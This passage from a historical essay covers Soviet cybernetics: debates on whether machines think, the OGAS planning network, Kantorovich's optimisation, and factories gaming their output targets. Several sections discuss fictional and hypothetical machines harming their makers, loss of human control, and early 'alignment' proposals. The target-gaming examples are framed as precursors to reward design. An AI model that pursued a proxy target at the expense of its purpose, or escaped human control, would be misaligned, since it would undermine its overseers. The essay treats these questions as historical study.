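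The story appeared in May 1961, probably too soon to be a reply to Kolmogorov's lecture, but it attacks the same functional idea of thought. MDWiki's *Anatoly Dneprov (writer)* and Kirtchik connect the story with the American philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument, published in 1980. Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language.

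Dneprov put the main weakness of the argument into the story himself. A delegate called Golovin objects that no single neuron has thoughts either, and that a thought is the joint product of many neurons. Zarubin answers that in that case the air over the stadium must have been full of "machine superthoughts", and Golovin sits down. This ridicules the objection without refuting it. If a whole could not understand anything because its parts did not, brains could not think. Zarubin also cites Turing for the idea that one must become a machine to find out whether it thinks. Turing mentioned that idea only to reject it, since it would equally prevent anyone from knowing that other people think.

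The story better illustrates who sets the aims. Zarubin alone set the game's purpose, and the participants served it for hours without knowing what it was. Golovin has an answer to this too, from an earlier exchange in which he asks his room-mate whether he isn't programmed himself. When the room-mate says that he composed his own program, Golovin replies that a large machine can do the same. But the game also shows that a system can carry out a purpose without understanding it. If Zarubin had encoded something harmful, the 1,400 participants would have carried it out just as patiently.

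### Dignity and control

Kolmogorov ended his lecture with what he called the ethical side of cybernetics. He thought many people rejected its ideas because they found it degrading to be material systems that someone could copy, or even encode and send by telegraph. He saw nothing degrading in this. He wanted people to give up their "silly and senseless fear" of being imitated by automata and take satisfaction in being able to make such complex things.

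In these pages Kolmogorov was responding to a fear for human dignity. He did not discuss whether people could correct or stop a thinking machine, although he had said earlier that aims change in the course of evolution. He knew of the possibility, because in the same lecture he called a story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem about a machine that wants to control humanity interesting and witty. He then moved on to whether intelligent aliens might resemble mould on a rock.

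Other contributors to the 1968 collection did discuss loss of control. The mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn thought that designers could give a machine a will by programming it with a goal for its existence. He accepted that machines hostile to people were possible in principle. One of his two main reasons for not fearing them was that no one could build a computer alone. The work takes large institutes, he argued, and it would be hard to persuade all of them to commit collective suicide. This is a reasonable answer to the risk of malice, but it does not address a mistake shared by everyone in an institute.

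Dorodnitsyn's second reason was that designers could give machines a purpose as basic as the instinct for self-preservation that evolution gave people. This purpose would be to preserve their masters, and the machine would use feedback to find its own way of achieving it. He compared such a machine to a dog, which serves its master even when its master beats it. Today this would be called a plan for alignment. It nearly reverses the criterion that Borshchev and colleagues had suggested, since the machine would protect its masters instead of itself.

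Dorodnitsyn's plan has gaps that he did not discuss. He let the machine choose its own means, so it could keep people alive by locking them up. If Kolmogorov was right, a machine that copied itself with variations might not keep its original purpose. The dog is also an awkward model. Dorodnitsyn reminded readers of Chekhov's Kashtanka, who leaves a kind master for a worse one because he owned her first, and a machine with that kind of loyalty would be safe only for its owner.

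The Polish author K. Fiałkowski was less confident. He wrote that living with machines would become "problem No. 1" for civilisation once they could formulate problems that their designers had not foreseen. He did not expect open conflict, because people would first have a period when they could still see that further development was unsafe. But he added that they might not want to see it, and that they would then no longer make the decisions. He proposed connecting human brains directly to computers until nobody could tell them apart. He admitted that the resulting humanity would have little in common with the present one, so it is debatable whether this solves the problem. He thought a device comparable to the brain was hundreds of years away.

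In his essay, Lem dismissed the revolt of the machines as an old myth about Satan. Yet he also wrote that nobody knew whether automata would develop some individuality beyond a certain threshold of complexity, and he told readers to prepare for troubles they could not yet imagine. The science-fiction writer S. Gansovsky argued that machines would not drive humanity from the Earth, because a machine cannot be a person. In his view, a computer that stored *War and Peace* could supply the next line on request, but without a life in society it would not know the novel in any sense that matters. He may have been right about that, but it does not settle whether machines could displace people, since they would not need a personality to do so.

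Kolman used the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, to discuss whether machines could have aims of their own. He quoted Norbert Wiener's version, in which a rabbi makes the golem to chop wood and carry water, and one day goes out without removing the note that animates it. While he is away, it chops up his furniture and floods his rooms. Wiener then warned that educated workers might refuse to serve automated factories. Kolman replied only to this warning and did not say how communism would deal with a machine that kept working unsupervised. He blamed the danger of such refusals on capitalism and expected people under communism to accept collective discipline willingly.

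Dneprov's other fiction deals with this kind of danger. In "Crabs on the Island", from the late 1950s, an engineer releases a self-copying metal crab on an island, hoping that competition for metal will breed a better weapon, and one of the improved crabs kills him. The blurb of *More soviet*, an English-language anthology with an introduction by Isaac Asimov, describes another Dneprov story, in which a robot goes after her creator with a scalpel to study his nervous system. These machines do harm while collecting metal or information, not out of hatred. The view that machines are tools does not imply that they are safe, so Dneprov could deny in "The Game" that machines think and still write about machines that kill.

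### The tool view prevails

In 1986 Germogen Pospelov, a retired air force general and specialist in automatic control, told the Academy of Sciences that artificial intelligence "in the literal sense of the word" did not exist and never would. He was then asking the Academy to set up a council on artificial intelligence. Kirtchik calls this paradoxical, but the denial probably helped Pospelov, because he could argue for new computer technology without defending any claim about minds.

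Kirtchik finds that scientists, philosophers and engineers gradually came to agree that machines were tools. Supporters of this view argued that thought is a product of society, an argument the philosopher Evald Ilyenkov developed furthest. They also often argued that computers only reproduce existing patterns, while people create new ones. Kolmogorov continued to think that scientists should investigate the question, but he too described himself as a great sceptic in practice.

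The consensus had an odd effect on what counted as AI. Soviet researchers wanted their programs to simulate human thinking, as in Dmitry Pospelov's work on control, but denied that the programs themselves thought. They often classified Kaissa, a world computer chess champion, as operations research because it did not choose its moves as a human player would.

The tool view was a largely accurate description of the computers that Soviet engineers had in 1986, and it kept responsibility with the people who built and used them. Germogen Pospelov took it further in a 1985 book, writing that a computer can produce the same results as human creative work only because people have put their knowledge and intellect into it, and that a chess tournament with a computer is really a tournament between programmers. But a program can beat the people who wrote it, as one would expect from Glushkov's 1962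 remarks, and the tournament might have a different winner if the programmers played the games themselves.

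## Plans to run the Soviet economy through a computer network

Glushkov was starting to design a computer system for economic planning when he told the 1962 Moscow conference that such planning already required machines cleverer than their creators. People would set the system's aims, as the view of machines as tools required, but no official could have repeated its calculations by hand.

### An economy too large for paper

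The Soviet state set output targets for its factories and decided who would receive their products. The State Planning Committee, known as Gosplan, had to make these targets agree. More tractors require more steel, more steel requires more coal, and coal mines need machinery that contains steel. The Russian-born American economist Wassily Leontief had put such relations into equations. Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the total output of product *i*, *a<sub>ij</sub>* the amount of it that goes into one unit of product *j*, and *d<sub>i</sub>* the amount left over for final use. Then for each of *n* products

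*x<sub>i</sub>* = *a<sub>i1</sub>x<sub>1</sub>* + *a<sub>i2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>* + … + *a<sub>in</sub>x<sub>n</sub>* + *d<sub>i</sub>*

The planner chooses every *d* and solves for every *x*. The usual method needs about *n*³/3 multiplications for *n* products, so doubling the number of products makes the work eight times as long. For 1,000 products, it needs about 333 million multiplications. A clerk who did one every ten seconds, day and night, would need more than a century, while a computer that did 10,000 operations a second would finish within a day. Planners who worked on paper had to use rough balances instead.

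Delays also made planning harder. A ministry that learns in June of a shortage in January may send materials to a factory that no longer needs them, the kind of late correction Wiener had warned about. Hiring more clerks would not have solved this. According to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, Glushkov estimated in 1962 that the planning bureaucracy would grow almost fortyfold by 1980 if it kept its paper methods. Nobody would have allowed that much growth, so the estimate is more useful as an argument against paper methods than as a forecast. In the same year, Aksel Berg promised that machines would solve "the problem of continuous optimal planning and control".

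The CIA (1964) made the argument more carefully in a study of Soviet research on artificial intelligence. It wrote that Soviet officials considered decision-making machines essential for managing an increasingly complex economy. According to the study, officials faced two kinds of difficult decisions. People could not handle decisions with complete data in overwhelming quantities at all, and decisions with incomplete data were quickly becoming too hard for them.

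The case is strong on arithmetic and speed but weaker on data, because the coefficients in Leontief's equations have to come from factories, and a manager can make his targets easier to meet by overstating his needs. The case also assumes that a centre should make these decisions. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who assessed Soviet cybernetics for the White House, noted that the Soviets were collecting a lot of economic data but that nobody had worked out how to use it well.

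### Kitov's letters

Anatoly Kitov, the army computer specialist who had drafted the 1955 defence of cybernetics, wrote to Nikita Khrushchev in January 1959. He proposed that the state replace management by command with management by calculation and link the country's large computers into one network in stages. Peters (2009), in *Why the Soviet Internet Failed*, concludes that Kitov was apparently the first person anywhere to propose a national computer network for civilian use. A commission under Berg supported the proposal, and in October the government responded by ordering a computing centre for Gosplan, but not a network.

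That autumn Kitov wrote again and enclosed a 200-page draft, later known as the "Red Book". To save money, he now proposed a network for both military and economic use. Gerovitch explains in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that military computing centres would have little to process in peacetime, so they could work on economic problems until a war began. Kitov wanted to put the main centres in protected bunkers and have everyone use them remotely.

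The plan made good use of idle computers, but the army would have taken them back at the start of a war. An economy that had come to depend on them would then have lost its planning system just when it had to reorganise.

The Defence Ministry had other objections. According to the biography of Kitov that Flores published, he bypassed his superiors and opened his proposal with criticism of the ministry's leaders. The Party leadership then sent the proposal to the same ministry for review. Kitov lost his Party membership, his place in the armed forces and his post as head of the ministry's first computing centre, which he had created. He was also barred from senior positions. The morning after his expulsion, his family found him at his desk writing another article. He later built management systems for the radio industry, with Glushkov, and for the Ministry of Health.

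### The design of OGAS

Glushkov liked to mention that he had first learned about computers from Kitov's textbook. His own planned network was purely civilian. In *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, which he dictated in hospital in January 1982, he recalled that Alexei Kosygin, who became prime minister in 1964, had personally asked him for a design. He worked on it from 1962 to 1964 and sent it to the government, which made no decision.

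OGAS was to have three layers. Up to 20,000 local centres would collect figures where people produced or used goods and send them to regional centres, which would process them and pass the results to a main centre in Moscow. Revised plans and instructions would travel back down the same way. If OGAS is compared to a thermostat, the reports were the temperature reading, the plan was the setting, and the instructions were the correction. *The Soviet web* (Reynolds, 2017) adds that electronic receipts were to replace money.

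Estimates of the cost differ. Reynolds gives 20 billion rubles and about 300,000 operators, while the P2P Foundation gives "no less than 100 billion rubles", with savings of five times the investment over the first fifteen years. Five times 20 billion is 100 billion, so the higher figure may be the expected return, mistaken for the cost. Glushkov warned that the work would take three or four five-year plans and cost more than the nuclear and space programmes combined. Other accounts put the time needed at thirty years.

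The machines would have automatically collected data, calculated plans and, with electronic receipts, settled payments. The government would have chosen the aims, including what the plan should maximise. It is less clear how much the machines would have decided, especially whether an official could have changed a calculated plan and what would then have happened to all the other plans that depended on it.

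Glushkov's work in factories gives some idea of his approach. Steelmakers using a Bessemer converter, which blows air through molten iron to burn off carbon, had to stop the 12- to 14-minute process at the right moment. If they aimed for 0.3 per cent carbon and went slightly below it, the steel was no good for rails. So they stopped early, waited 30 to 40 minutes for a laboratory analysis, and often had to blow in more air. Glushkov's team sent sensor readings from the plant by telegraph to a computer in Kyiv. At first the computer only monitored the process while his programmers corrected their program. Then it began to advise the operator, who still worked the controls.

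He explained this arrangement by saying that no director would trust a converter to a machine he did not understand. If the steel solidified inside, the plant would have to blow the converter up, at a cost of tens of millions of rubles. To persuade the directors, Glushkov arranged contests in which the best operators ran production for three days, and then any operator ran it for three days with the computer's advice. By his account, the advised operators did better everywhere, with gains of 10 to 12 per cent in steel and 4 per cent in soda. These are an inventor's recollections of short trials, but the comparison favored the unaided side, which had the best operators.

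The method does not transfer easily to a whole economy. The steelmakers knew what carbon content they wanted and could measure it within an hour. A national plan has no single target, its results take months or years to appear, and planners cannot suspend it for three days to make a comparison.

### The refusal of 1970

In the late 1960s the Soviet leaders learned of ARPANET, the computer network that the Pentagon's research agency was building. According to TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was*, this made them willing to hear proposals, and Glushkov submitted OGAS in its most ambitious form. He told members of the Politburo, the Party's highest body, that if they did not build it, economic difficulties in the later 1970s would force them to reconsider it anyway. On 1 October 1970 they refused to fund it.

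Gosplan, the Central Statistical Administration and the industrial ministries opposed the plan. According to TheArticle, they were afraid of losing influence. The finance ministry under Vasily Garbuzov also opposed it. Officials told Glushkov that the Party did not need optimisation because it had its own methods, such as calling a meeting of Stakhanovites, workers celebrated for exceeding their quotas. Unlike Kitov, Glushkov kept his post and continued to receive medals.

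The leaders did not object to computers as such. In the months around New Year 1970, they decided to give the Central Committee its own computing centre, according to Pivovarov (2023), *Из истории создания Информационно-вычислительного центра ЦК КПСС (1969-1970 гг.)*, which is based on Party archives.

The Soviet Union also had too few computers. Lithuania had nine in 1968. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, which the Academy of Sciences set up in 1963 to work out a national system, received its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a local school. Its first "network" consisted of two machines. When its economists asked the Defence Ministry to share the military network, the ministry replied that it got all the money it asked for while the economists got none, and that if the two cooperated, neither would get any.

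RAND, an American research organisation that followed Soviet computing, noted that the Five-Year Plan of November 1971 did not reflect the emphasis that year's Party congress had placed on computers. By then Glushkov was calling an overall network premature. He may have changed his mind or been waiting for a better moment.

The government paid for separate management systems in factories and ministries instead of OGAS. Glushkov tried to keep them compatible. His institute built a model system at a radio plant in Kuntsevo, and he obtained orders for some 600 systems in nine ministries to follow it. Only the Ministry of Machine Building really did, because it had started late and had no system of its own to protect. Other ministries attached the Kuntsevo name to systems they already had.

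Nautilus reports that the number of documents circulating in the economy each year rose from about 4 billion in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, or 3,000 for every citizen. It also reports that a factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to start making an ordinary flat iron. Glushkov had predicted that the bureaucracy would grow fortyfold without computers. Its paperwork grew two-hundredfold even with them, although the two figures measure different things. The computers did not necessarily cause the increase, but they clearly did not prevent it.

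### Gerovitch and Peters on the failure

Gerovitch attributes the failure to political power. In his Baltic Worlds essay, he argues that computerised decision-making threatened the established hierarchy and that officials gradually weakened the reform through endless reviews and reorganisations. When they did introduce computers, they left the management structure unchanged. *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) quotes his conclusion that the reformers relied on a "technological tool whose uses the government itself defined".

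In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters credits ARPANET to well-managed state subsidies and collaborative research, and blames the Soviet failure to build a national network partly on unregulated competition between agencies for resources. In his account, which reverses the usual picture of the Cold War, the Soviet state lacked the coordination that people admired or feared it for.

These explanations overlap, since Gerovitch also describes the ministries as separate fiefdoms, but they differ over what would have helped. If Gerovitch is right, a modest project that threatened nobody's authority might have succeeded. He suggests that ARPANET may have been feasible because it set out only to share computers among researchers. If Peters is right, even a modest network would have needed somebody to make rival agencies cooperate. The remark about Stakhanovites fits Gerovitch's explanation better,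 and the Defence Ministry's reply about money fits Peters's. The fate of the Kuntsevo system seems to fit both, because the ministries were protecting their authority and their earlier investments.

Neither explanation shows that OGAS would have worked if the Politburo had paid for it. The Times Higher Education review of *How Not to Network a Nation* calls the design rigidly directed, almost the opposite of the flexible American networks that could route messages around a fault. The closest thing to a trial was in Chile in the early 1970s, where the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer worked on a comparable system with only two computers until the military coup of 1973 ended the project.

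### The American alarm

Some American officials took the Soviet plans more seriously than the Politburo did. In August 1961 senior CIA researchers reported that the Soviets were ready to apply cybernetic control to "the shaping of society as a whole". On 15 October 1962 John Ford, who led the agency's work on Soviet cybernetics, was briefing Robert Kennedy and other officials on the threat when news of Soviet missiles in Cuba arrived. Five days later President Kennedy's assistant Arthur Schlesinger wrote that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have whole industries under the control of "self-teaching computers". He concluded that "we are finished" if America went on neglecting cybernetics.

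Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to look into it. Wiesner's panel was unimpressed. Arrow thought that Soviet mathematical planning was no more than what American corporations already did for themselves, and the AI pioneer Herbert Simon later recalled that the panel had called the CIA document a fairy story. Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964 and found one modern automated factory, which bottled champagne. Yet in 1966 the CIA still listed 350 computing centres that might become nodes in the government's "nervous system".

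Gerovitch thinks that the analysts mistook the enthusiasm of Soviet cyberneticists for government policy. The CIA's 1964 study of artificial intelligence was more sober about the research itself, noting that work on machines that could plan was at a very early stage. But it too predicted that such machines would be especially useful to a "relatively monolithic system", a description that the ministries' behaviour hardly supports.

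### What the planners worried about

The planners named three dangers, all of them in the system they wanted to replace. Officials received more information than they could read, it came late, and the people who supplied it had reasons to distort it. Glushkov knew the last problem from his own institute, where his deputies spent six months trying to divide up the rooms without success. Departments often counted the same workplaces two or three times, which he called the basis of all the frauds. His solution was to have a technical employee keep files on every room and the chief engineer set standards for the space that equipment needed, so that nobody had to negotiate. OGAS would have applied much the same idea to the national economy.

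A faster network would have made planning safer by reducing delay, since planners with recent figures can correct mistakes while they are small. It would have done less to reduce distortion, because it would have carried false figures faster too, and Gerovitch reports that lower officials kept sending up overly optimistic figures after the computers came.

Three other dangers, including an error at the centre, are much harder to find in the planners' case for the network. At a steelworks, Glushkov guarded against machine error by testing programs without letting them control the process and by keeping an operator between the computer and the converter. In a national network, a wrong coefficient in Moscow could have misdirected thousands of factories at once. The existing system had a crude protection against this, because managers exchanged accurate information locally and unofficially, much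 as people traded on the black market. By recording every transaction, the network might have stopped these exchanges as well as the fraud.

Glushkov's experience of managing people also gave him a reason to be cautious about central control. He gave each deputy an area, and if a deputy had spent an hour and a half on a decision, he refused to reverse it after a five-minute conversation. He found that this worked with two levels of management but less well with three or more, because the people in the middle tried to decide everything themselves. OGAS had three levels, but perhaps he thought that computers would not have this weakness. For laboratory equipment, at least, he recommended processing most data on the spot to avoid overloading a central machine. Other Soviet researchers went further and studied control without any centre.

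The planners also had little reason to mention the danger of surveillance. If electronic receipts had replaced money, the state could have recorded everything a person bought. Peters argues that cybernetics attracted officials partly because it seemed to offer total control of information without Stalin's violence. A scientist who needed the Party's money would therefore have gained little by presenting that control as a risk.

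The last danger is a machine that nobody can overrule in practice. The steelworker could ignore the computer's advice and answer for the result. But an official who changed one figure in a national plan would have disrupted supplies to many other factories, and he could not have worked out by hand which ones. He might never have dared to overrule the machine, even if he kept the formal authority to do so. That would be a form of loss of control, even though the machine would have no aims of its own.

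Glushkov's answer to who would stay in command was that a machine could be smarter than a person or a group but never smarter than human society as a whole, because people had created machines for their own use. This argument appears in the CIA's account of the 1962 conference but not in the Soviet report. It explains why people have the right to command machines, but not how they would manage to. In 1982 he still saw human participation mainly as a temporary stage. He expected computers to produce scientific papers first in dialogue with people "and then independently", and he hoped they would eventually design experiments, build theories and replace old theories on their own. Even in the steelworks, he had left the controls to the operator mainly because he understood the directors' fears.

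## What a planning computer should maximise

A computer network could have helped Soviet planners make their targets consistent, but a consistent plan can still be a bad one. P2P Foundation's *Soviet Central Planning* points out that balancing flows of steel and coal could not show planners whether a plan was good, let alone the best available. To choose between workable plans, a computer needs an objective function, the quantity that planners tell it to maximise or minimise. Soviet mathematical economists argued for years about what that quantity should be and who had the right to choose it.

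### Kantorovich's valuations

The mathematician Leonid Kantorovich came to economics through a problem in plywood production. *In the service of plenty*, a study of his career, describes how engineers from the Plywood Trust asked him in 1938 how to get the most out of veneer-cutting machines that handled different materials at different speeds. He expressed the limits as inequalities, found a general way to solve such problems and published it in a booklet in 1939. The method, which economists now call linear programming, finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums.

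The calculation also gives each resource a valuation, which the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* calls a shadow price. It measures how much the objective would improve if planners had one more unit of that resource. Kantorovich first called these numbers "resolving multipliers". According to Koopmans, the American economist who shared the 1975 Nobel prize with him, Kantorovich renamed them "objectively determined valuations" in his 1959 book. His critics easily noticed that the new name avoided the word "price".

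A small example shows how much depends on the objective. A plant has 10 tonnes of steel and 100 hours of labour, and every tonne of nails uses a tonne of steel. Large nails take 2 hours a tonne and small nails take 20. If the plant makes *L* tonnes of large nails and *S* tonnes of small ones, the limits are *L* + *S* ≤ 10 for steel and 2*L* + 20*S* ≤ 100 for labour. Here are the results for three objectives:

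| What the planners maximise | Large nails (tonnes) | Small nails (tonnes) | Gain from one more tonne of steel | Gain from one more hour of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total tonnes | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal amounts of each kind | 4.55 | 4.55 | 0 | 1/22 of a tonne of each |
| Total value, if a tonne of small nails counts as three of large | 5.56 | 4.44 | 7/9 | 1/9 |

A target in tonnes allows small nails. The plant could make up to 4.44 tonnes of them and still reach a total of 10 tonnes, but that would take all 100 hours of labour, while 10 tonnes of large nails take only 20. The extra work doesn't count towards the target, so a manager will make large nails. If the target is equal amounts of each size, labour runs out while almost a tonne of steel is left over, so the valuation of steel falls to zero. A ministry that followed the valuations would send this plant more steel under the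 tonnage target and more workers under the equal-amounts target. The valuations are therefore objective only in the sense that everyone who accepts the same goal and the same data will calculate the same numbers.

Officials at Gosplan disliked the method from the start. At a meeting in 1943, the statistician Boris Yastremskii told Kantorovich that "the fascist Pareto" also talked about optimum, which was a dangerous association at the time. In 1954 Gosplan's economists raised the more serious objections that the method required too much information and computing power, and that its prices contradicted Marx's labour theory of value because it also assigned values to resources other than labour. They did accept it for cutting materials and planning transport at the local level.

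Kantorovich tried to reconcile his valuations with Marx in an appendix to the 1959 book, where he showed that they were proportional to the labour required in the optimal plan. The American statistician Cosma Shalizi objects that the same proof works for any other input, so it would equally support a water or electricity theory of value (*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, 2012). The nail plant raises a similar difficulty, because an extra hour of labour there is worth nothing when the target is total tonnes.

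### One goal for a whole society

The Central Economic Mathematical Institute (TsEMI) wanted to extend optimisation to the entire country through its main project, the "system of optimal functioning of the economy". TsEMI's director Fedorenko (1973) explained in *On the Elaboration of a System of Optimal Functioning* that every part of the economy, from the single enterprise to Gosplan, was to make optimal decisions. The project would have supplied the software for OGAS.

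But optimal by what measure? Ericson (2018), in *The Growth and Marcescence of SOFE*, distinguishes three answers:

- Kantorovich and Aron Katsenelinboigen worked with models in which political leaders set the targets or the structure of output, and the computer then found the largest production or the lowest cost.
- Vasily Nemchinov, the economist who had founded the laboratory from which TsEMI grew, favoured an objective built on "rational, scientifically based norms".
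- Viktor Volkonskii favoured an objective based on what users demanded, with feedback similar to that of a market.

These proposals would have put different people in charge. Political targets would have preserved the Party's authority, but the Party would have had to state its priorities as numbers and accept the results. Norms would have given much of the choice to specialists. If demand had set the objective, buyers would have decided, and the Party could hardly have kept claiming to know what society needed. Even a goal the Party wrote itself would have restricted its officials. A regional secretary who wanted a new steelworks would have had to show that it raised the agreed total. Sutela, in *Talous ja politiikka sosialismissa*, calls this kind of proposal "rationalizing" socialism, meaning that fixed criteria guide the economy, and distinguishes it from reforms that would have made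 the economy a field of independent activity.

Many leaders nevertheless liked the mathematics. Katsenelinboigen, who had worked at TsEMI and later emigrated, explained in *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union* (1986) that computers seemed to promise a better economy without changing the political system, whereas market reforms threatened the leaders' power to appoint people. He thought that economic success depended partly on the ability to limit leaders' intentions, "which may not always be good". An objective function chosen by those leaders could not limit their intentions. Critics in the 1960s had already called the effort an attempt to build a golden cage.

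Katsenelinboigen thought TsEMI's main theoretical achievement was to connect a goal for the whole economy with goals for its parts. The centre would calculate prices from the overall problem, and each enterprise would then maximise its profit at those prices. In the nail plant example, if a tonne of small nails counts three times as much as a tonne of large ones, steel costs 7/9 a tonne and labour 1/9 an hour. A tonne of large nails then costs 7/9 + 2/9 = 1, and a tonne of small nails costs 7/9 + 20/9 = 3. Each kind costs what it is worth, so the manager breaks even on both and would make a loss with any wasteful method. But he has no reason to prefer the right mixture, so the centre would still have to tell him how much of each to make, or he would have to find out from his customers.

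Fedorenko conceded in 1968 that such prices performed the function of a market. Ananyin and Melnik (2025) quote his suggestion that "value mechanism" would be a better term, because it tied prices to the economy's criterion of optimality and to social utility. The choice of words soon mattered more, because after Soviet troops suppressed the Prague Spring that year, economists had to make ritual criticisms of "market socialism".

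All of this required an overall criterion, and TsEMI never agreed on one. Victor Polterovich, who worked there, writes in *Mathematical Economics in the Era of Socialism, and Transition to the Market* (2024) that long debates made no progress. He describes one camp that wanted computers to draw up the national plan, which might have strengthened the centre. The other camp, probably the stronger, believed that central planning could not be efficient and argued in veiled language for decentralisation, and later for competition. Official documents named goals, such as growth in national income, but Polterovich finds that actual decisions did not maximise any of them.

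A dispute about investment shows the difficulty in practice. Planners compared projects by the sum *C* + *EK*, where *C* is the yearly running cost, *K* the capital cost and *E* the yearly return they required on capital. Suppose a power plant costs 100 million rubles more than its rival but saves 12 million a year. It is the better choice if *E* is 10 per cent, but not if it is 15 per cent. The mathematical economists wanted a single rate for the whole country, while traditional economists wanted a separate rate for each industry. Alexander Lurie, on the mathematical side, complained that with separate rates the railways might accept a fuel-saving power plant that the metal industry would reject.

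Polterovich defended the traditional view in 1985, to the discomfort of many colleagues. He showed that separate rates made sense if the state valued a ruble of transport output more than a ruble of metallurgy output. On this account, the leaders had an unwritten objective function, which economists could try to infer from their decisions. The idea is ingenious but risky, because an economist with enough freedom to choose the weights can make almost any decision look optimal. Inferring what leaders valued also does not show that they valued the right things.

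Gosplan avoided the question of what to maximise. According to Ericson, it treated TsEMI's optimal plans as forecasts at best, without the binding force of a real plan, and used them only in preliminary discussions. Kantorovich also thought TsEMI's expectations were exaggerated, his son-in-law recalled. In the 1970s he left planning of the whole economy to others and worked on transport and other limited problems, where people could more easily agree on a goal.

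### Meeting the target and missing the purpose

While this debate continued, factories already had targets, usually in rubles, tonnes or units, and managers' rewards and reputations depended on meeting them. The British economist Alec Nove wrote in 1977 that Soviet sheet steel was notoriously thick and heavy for this reason, and that sheet glass had also been too heavy. A plant can meet a weight target with fewer sheets if each is thicker, even though builders need area rather than weight.

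A worse case occurred in agriculture in 1959, when Aleksei Larionov, the Party leader of the Ryazan region, promised to triple the region's meat deliveries to the state within a year. The region met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock and by buying meat elsewhere. Deliveries then collapsed, and Larionov killed himself in 1960. The target was meant to increase the supply of meat, but meeting it destroyed the herds that the supply depended on.

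The best-known example, the nail factory, has much weaker evidence. In the usual version, a factory with a target for the number of nails made tiny ones, and when planners changed the target to weight, it made a few enormous ones. Accounts rarely name the factory. The story may come from a cartoon printed around 1960 in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*, in which a worker asks who needs such a giant nail and an official replies that this is irrelevant because the factory has fulfilled its plan at once. The cartoonist may have been exaggerating a real case or repeating an existing joke. The cartoon is at least evidence that Soviet readers recognised the problem, since the magazine's editors could expect them to laugh.

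A real shortage of nails arose because planners had left a gap between two suppliers, not because anyone had gamed a target. *For want of nails* (*The Press*, 1973) relayed a report in *Pravda* that farm horses were going unshod. The main supplier of horseshoe nails had stopped making them at the start of the year, and the factory that was to take over did not plan to begin for several months.

Managers also influenced the targets. Ananyin and Melnik explain that enterprises had an interest in understating what they could produce, while planners had an interest in overstating it. Each side expected this of the other, which made both sides' figures less reliable. Evsei Liberman, an economist behind the reforms of 1965, noticed in 1955 that bonuses discouraged factories from revealing their reserves, so ministries had to guess each factory's real capacity from far away. Some managers also reported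 output that did not exist. A Soviet statistical official said in 1989 that the campaign against false reports concentrated on small enterprises and was weaker against more important culprits.

Supporters of TsEMI's theory took for granted that factories would report their capacity fully and accurately. Katsenelinboigen objected that a theory should derive honesty from people's interests instead of assuming it. In 1970, two control theorists, Vladimir Burkov and Alexander Lerner, tried to do this by designing incentives that would reward truthful reports. Lerner lost his job after he asked to emigrate to Israel, and according to Katsenelinboigen, the work did not develop much further.

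### Shalizi's case against the optimal plan

Shalizi gives planners a better starting point than they ever had. He lets them assume honest factories and complete data, and asks whether they could then calculate the best plan. For a linear program with *n* variables and *m* limits, and an allowed error of *ε*, the best guarantee he knew of required a number of steps proportional to

(*m* + *n*)<sup>3/2</sup> *n*<sup>2</sup> log(1/*ε*)

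If variables and limits grow together, computing time rises roughly as *n*<sup>3.5</sup>, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. Nove counted 12 million distinct Soviet products in 1983. Shalizi generously supposes that a computer could solve a problem of that size in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan must treat the same product in different places as different variables. With a thousand places, the computation would take about a thousand years.

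Accepting a rougher answer saves little computing time, because the time depends only on the logarithm of the allowed error. Calculating prices and letting enterprises do the rest, as TsEMI's decentralisers wanted, does not help either, because as far as anyone knew, finding the best prices was as hard as finding the best plan. Many real costs also violate the method's assumptions. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel however few passengers it carries, and no general method quickly solves large problems with such fixed costs.

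Two defenders of planning, Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, had given a partial answer before Shalizi wrote. They argued in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993) that each product directly uses only a few others, so a table of the economy consists mostly of zeros, and a computer can therefore balance a very large plan by repeated approximation in a reasonable time. This is a good reply about finding a consistent plan, but a weaker one about finding the best plan. Still, Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years comes from a guarantee that covers any linear program of that size, and an actual economy might be easier. He considers this possibility but doubts that an economy divides into separate problems, because every industry competes for the same labour.

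Bad data may be harder to overcome than slow computers. The blog post *Optimizing things in the USSR* speculates about whether the technical problems would matter as much in future, but it also mentions a researcher who spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data and only 10 per cent modelling, the part that faster computers would have shortened.

Shalizi also argues that, even with infinitely fast computers, nobody could say how many towels a diaper is worth and then do the same for millions of other goods in every town. Kantorovich usually avoided this problem by asking for the largest output in fixed proportions, like the equal amounts of nails, but somebody still has to choose the proportions. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would have to fill in the details, which also involve choices about what matters. A dictator would do no better, because one person can't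 have considered preferences about everything either.

The nail plant example suggests that this argument is slightly too strong. The mixture of 5.56 and 4.44 tonnes remains the best plan whether a tonne of small nails counts as 1.5 tonnes of large ones or as 9, so the planners need only a rough idea of what small nails are worth. Other plans will be more sensitive to these weights, and planners may not know in advance which ones. Rough weights also don't settle disagreements between people who want hospitals and people who want missiles.

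Shalizi thinks people also need a way to respond once they see the results, because they often dislike what they asked for. Markets provide this feedback, but he does not consider them neutral, since they give more weight to the wishes of people with more money. Cockshott and Cottrell proposed that consumers buy goods with labour tokens and that planners increase the output of whatever sells well. This would supply much of the feedback for consumer goods such as towels, but not for goods that consumers don't buy, such as missiles.

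Albert and Hahnel, who also support planning but favour councils of workers and consumers over a central board, doubt that even a democratic objective would be enough. In *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, they suppose that citizens vote on kinds of work as well as on goods, and conclude that central planning would still provide too little self-managed work. They add that people's preferences adapt to the jobs they have, so the plan would drift further from the best use of labour over time. If they are right, an objective function can help create the preferences it is supposed to measure.

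### Rewards in machine learning

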